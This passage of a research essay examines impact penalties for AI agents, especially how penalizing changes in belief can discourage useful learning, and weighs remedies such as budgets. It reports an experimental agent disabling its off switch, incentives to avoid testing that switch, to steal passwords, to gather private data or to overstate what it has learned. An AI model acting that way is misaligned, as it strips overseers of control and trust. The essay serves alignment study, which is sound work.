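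The most direct extension to beliefs comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His assistant has five aims in order of priority: deferring to a person, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. For the fourth, he extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the state. With k auxiliary goals, the penalty is

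(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here b is the assistant's belief before it acts, b′ is its belief after it has acted and seen the person's reply, and uᵢ gives each hidden state a score between 0 and 1. E_b[uᵢ] is the score the assistant expects under b.

This version of the penalty measures changes in belief about whatever the designers have listed, whether or not those changes give the assistant any power. Despite its name, it doesn't measure what the assistant could attain. If u is 1 when the safe is open, reading the note incurs no penalty, because the safe stays closed. If u is 1 when the combination is 4071, and the note contains that number, reading it incurs a penalty of 0.9999 if b′ takes the note into account. The penalty would be the same if the keypad had no electricity and the combination were useless.

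The penalty can also apply to a user's answer. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, if the assistant always asks, the user agrees only if she has version 2.0 of her operating system. If u is 1 for version 2.0, her agreement raises the assistant's estimate from 0.5 to 1, which adds a penalty of 0.5. Under Nayebi's theorem, the best policy has no penalty of this kind, but this can be true only if such replies leave the estimates unchanged. His assistant would ask anyway, because deference has a higher priority.

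Even with these priorities, a penalty can still deter the assistant from asking a useful question. The second aim includes a similar penalty for changing the estimated probability that the off switch works. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the switch works and can propose to test it. The test would change the estimate to 1 or 0, an average change of 0.18. If b′ includes the test result, the assistant therefore has a reason not to propose the test. The task can't outweigh this reason because it has the lowest priority.

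Nayebi's main text contains proofs but no experiments. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other penalty that explicitly addresses an agent's own knowledge, and no experiment that penalized an agent for learning and measured whether it stayed ignorant.

### Charging less often

A simple remedy is to go back to penalizing only losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. Free information never lowers that ability in expectation, so the agent could read the note, ask the user and look at the monitor without penalty. But in the experiments, the agent with this penalty disabled its off switch, and the penalty also wouldn't discourage it from stealing passwords.

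Designers could also penalize the agent only for gaining some kinds of information, such as credentials and private records. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to do this, since it replaces the Q-values in attainable utility preservation with any scoring function the designers choose. But they would have to specify which facts are dangerous, and a main attraction of attainable utility preservation was that nobody had to list the harms in advance. Some information may also be both necessary for a task and dangerous. A user's date of birth may be needed for a form and also be the combination to her safe, and a machine's manual may contain its default password.

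Designers could instead penalize the agent only for changes in its ability to pursue goals other than its task. An assistant whose job is to fetch a document from the safe would then receive no penalty for becoming able to fetch it. But the combination also lets the assistant take the jewellery, so if stealing is among the auxiliary goals, the penalty for reading the note is still 0.9999. A theorem in *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that this is common. If the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer program could specify, an action that changes the agent's ability to pursue its own goal always changes its ability to pursue some other goal too.

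The same post considers the opposite choice, using the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. The agent would then be penalized for reading the instructions for its task, but not for learning a combination it had no use for. The agent might find a use for the combination later, when its task changed.

### Budgets

A budget would let an agent learn a limited amount. In the 2018 post, Turner measures impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and suggests starting with a small budget and raising it until the agent becomes useful.

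One advantage of a budget on the total charge is that an agent can't avoid it by learning in small pieces. Suppose the agent comes across a safe's four-digit combination one digit at a time, can read each digit only once, and never expects to find another. The charges are then 0.0009, 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. They add up to 0.9999, the same as the charge for learning the whole combination at once, and a budget of 0.1 would stop the agent before the last digit. If the agent knew from the start that it could read all four, missing any one of them would lower its chance of opening the safe from 1 to 0.1. The charge for each digit would then be 0.9, and the same budget would stop the agent before the first.

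The size of the charge doesn't show how dangerous the information is. The delivery robot's charge for looking at the monitor was 1, slightly more than its charge for reading the safe's combination. Any budget that lets the robot check for the vase would also let it read the combination.

Competition may also push budgets up. Turner told AXRP that even if developers had a reliable "knob" for limiting impact, firms would be under pressure to turn it up a little more, and he expected someone to turn it too far. A firm would have an obvious reason to raise the budget if a low one kept its agent from reading manuals.

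*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces a fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. Someone would still have to decide which acts of learning count as violations. A low violation rate is also less reassuring when the violation is learning a password than when it is breaking a vase, because a single password may be enough for an agent to gain power.

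*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes an impact penalty that would start strict and fade as an AI system gathered evidence about what people value. This would reward learning with more freedom instead of discouraging it, but it would also give the system a reason to collect private information about people or to overstate how much it had learned.

### Charging when the agent uses what it knows

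The last option is to let the agent learn freely and penalize it when it acts on the information. The usual baseline can't do this because, once the agent has read the note, it can open the safe whether it enters the code now or waits a step. The penalty for entering the code is therefore zero under the goal of having the safe open. Designers would have to compare the agent with a version of itself that had never read the note. That version has a 0.0001 chance of opening the safe, so the penalty for entering the code would be 0.9999.

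This charge may come too late. An agent that has read a password can pass it to another agent, and if it enters the password itself, it may do the damage before it is charged. Some information also gives an agent influence before it does anything. If the councillor with the gambling debt learns that a man knows about it, she may vote for his road without waiting for a threat, and there is no action to charge him for.

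The comparison also brings back the incentive to stay ignorant. The delivery robot could now look at the monitor without penalty, but then taking the corridor it knows to be safe would incur a penalty of 1, because a robot that hadn't looked would have had only an even chance of achieving each of the two extra goals. Setting off without looking would still incur a penalty of only 0.5, so the robot would not look at the monitor.
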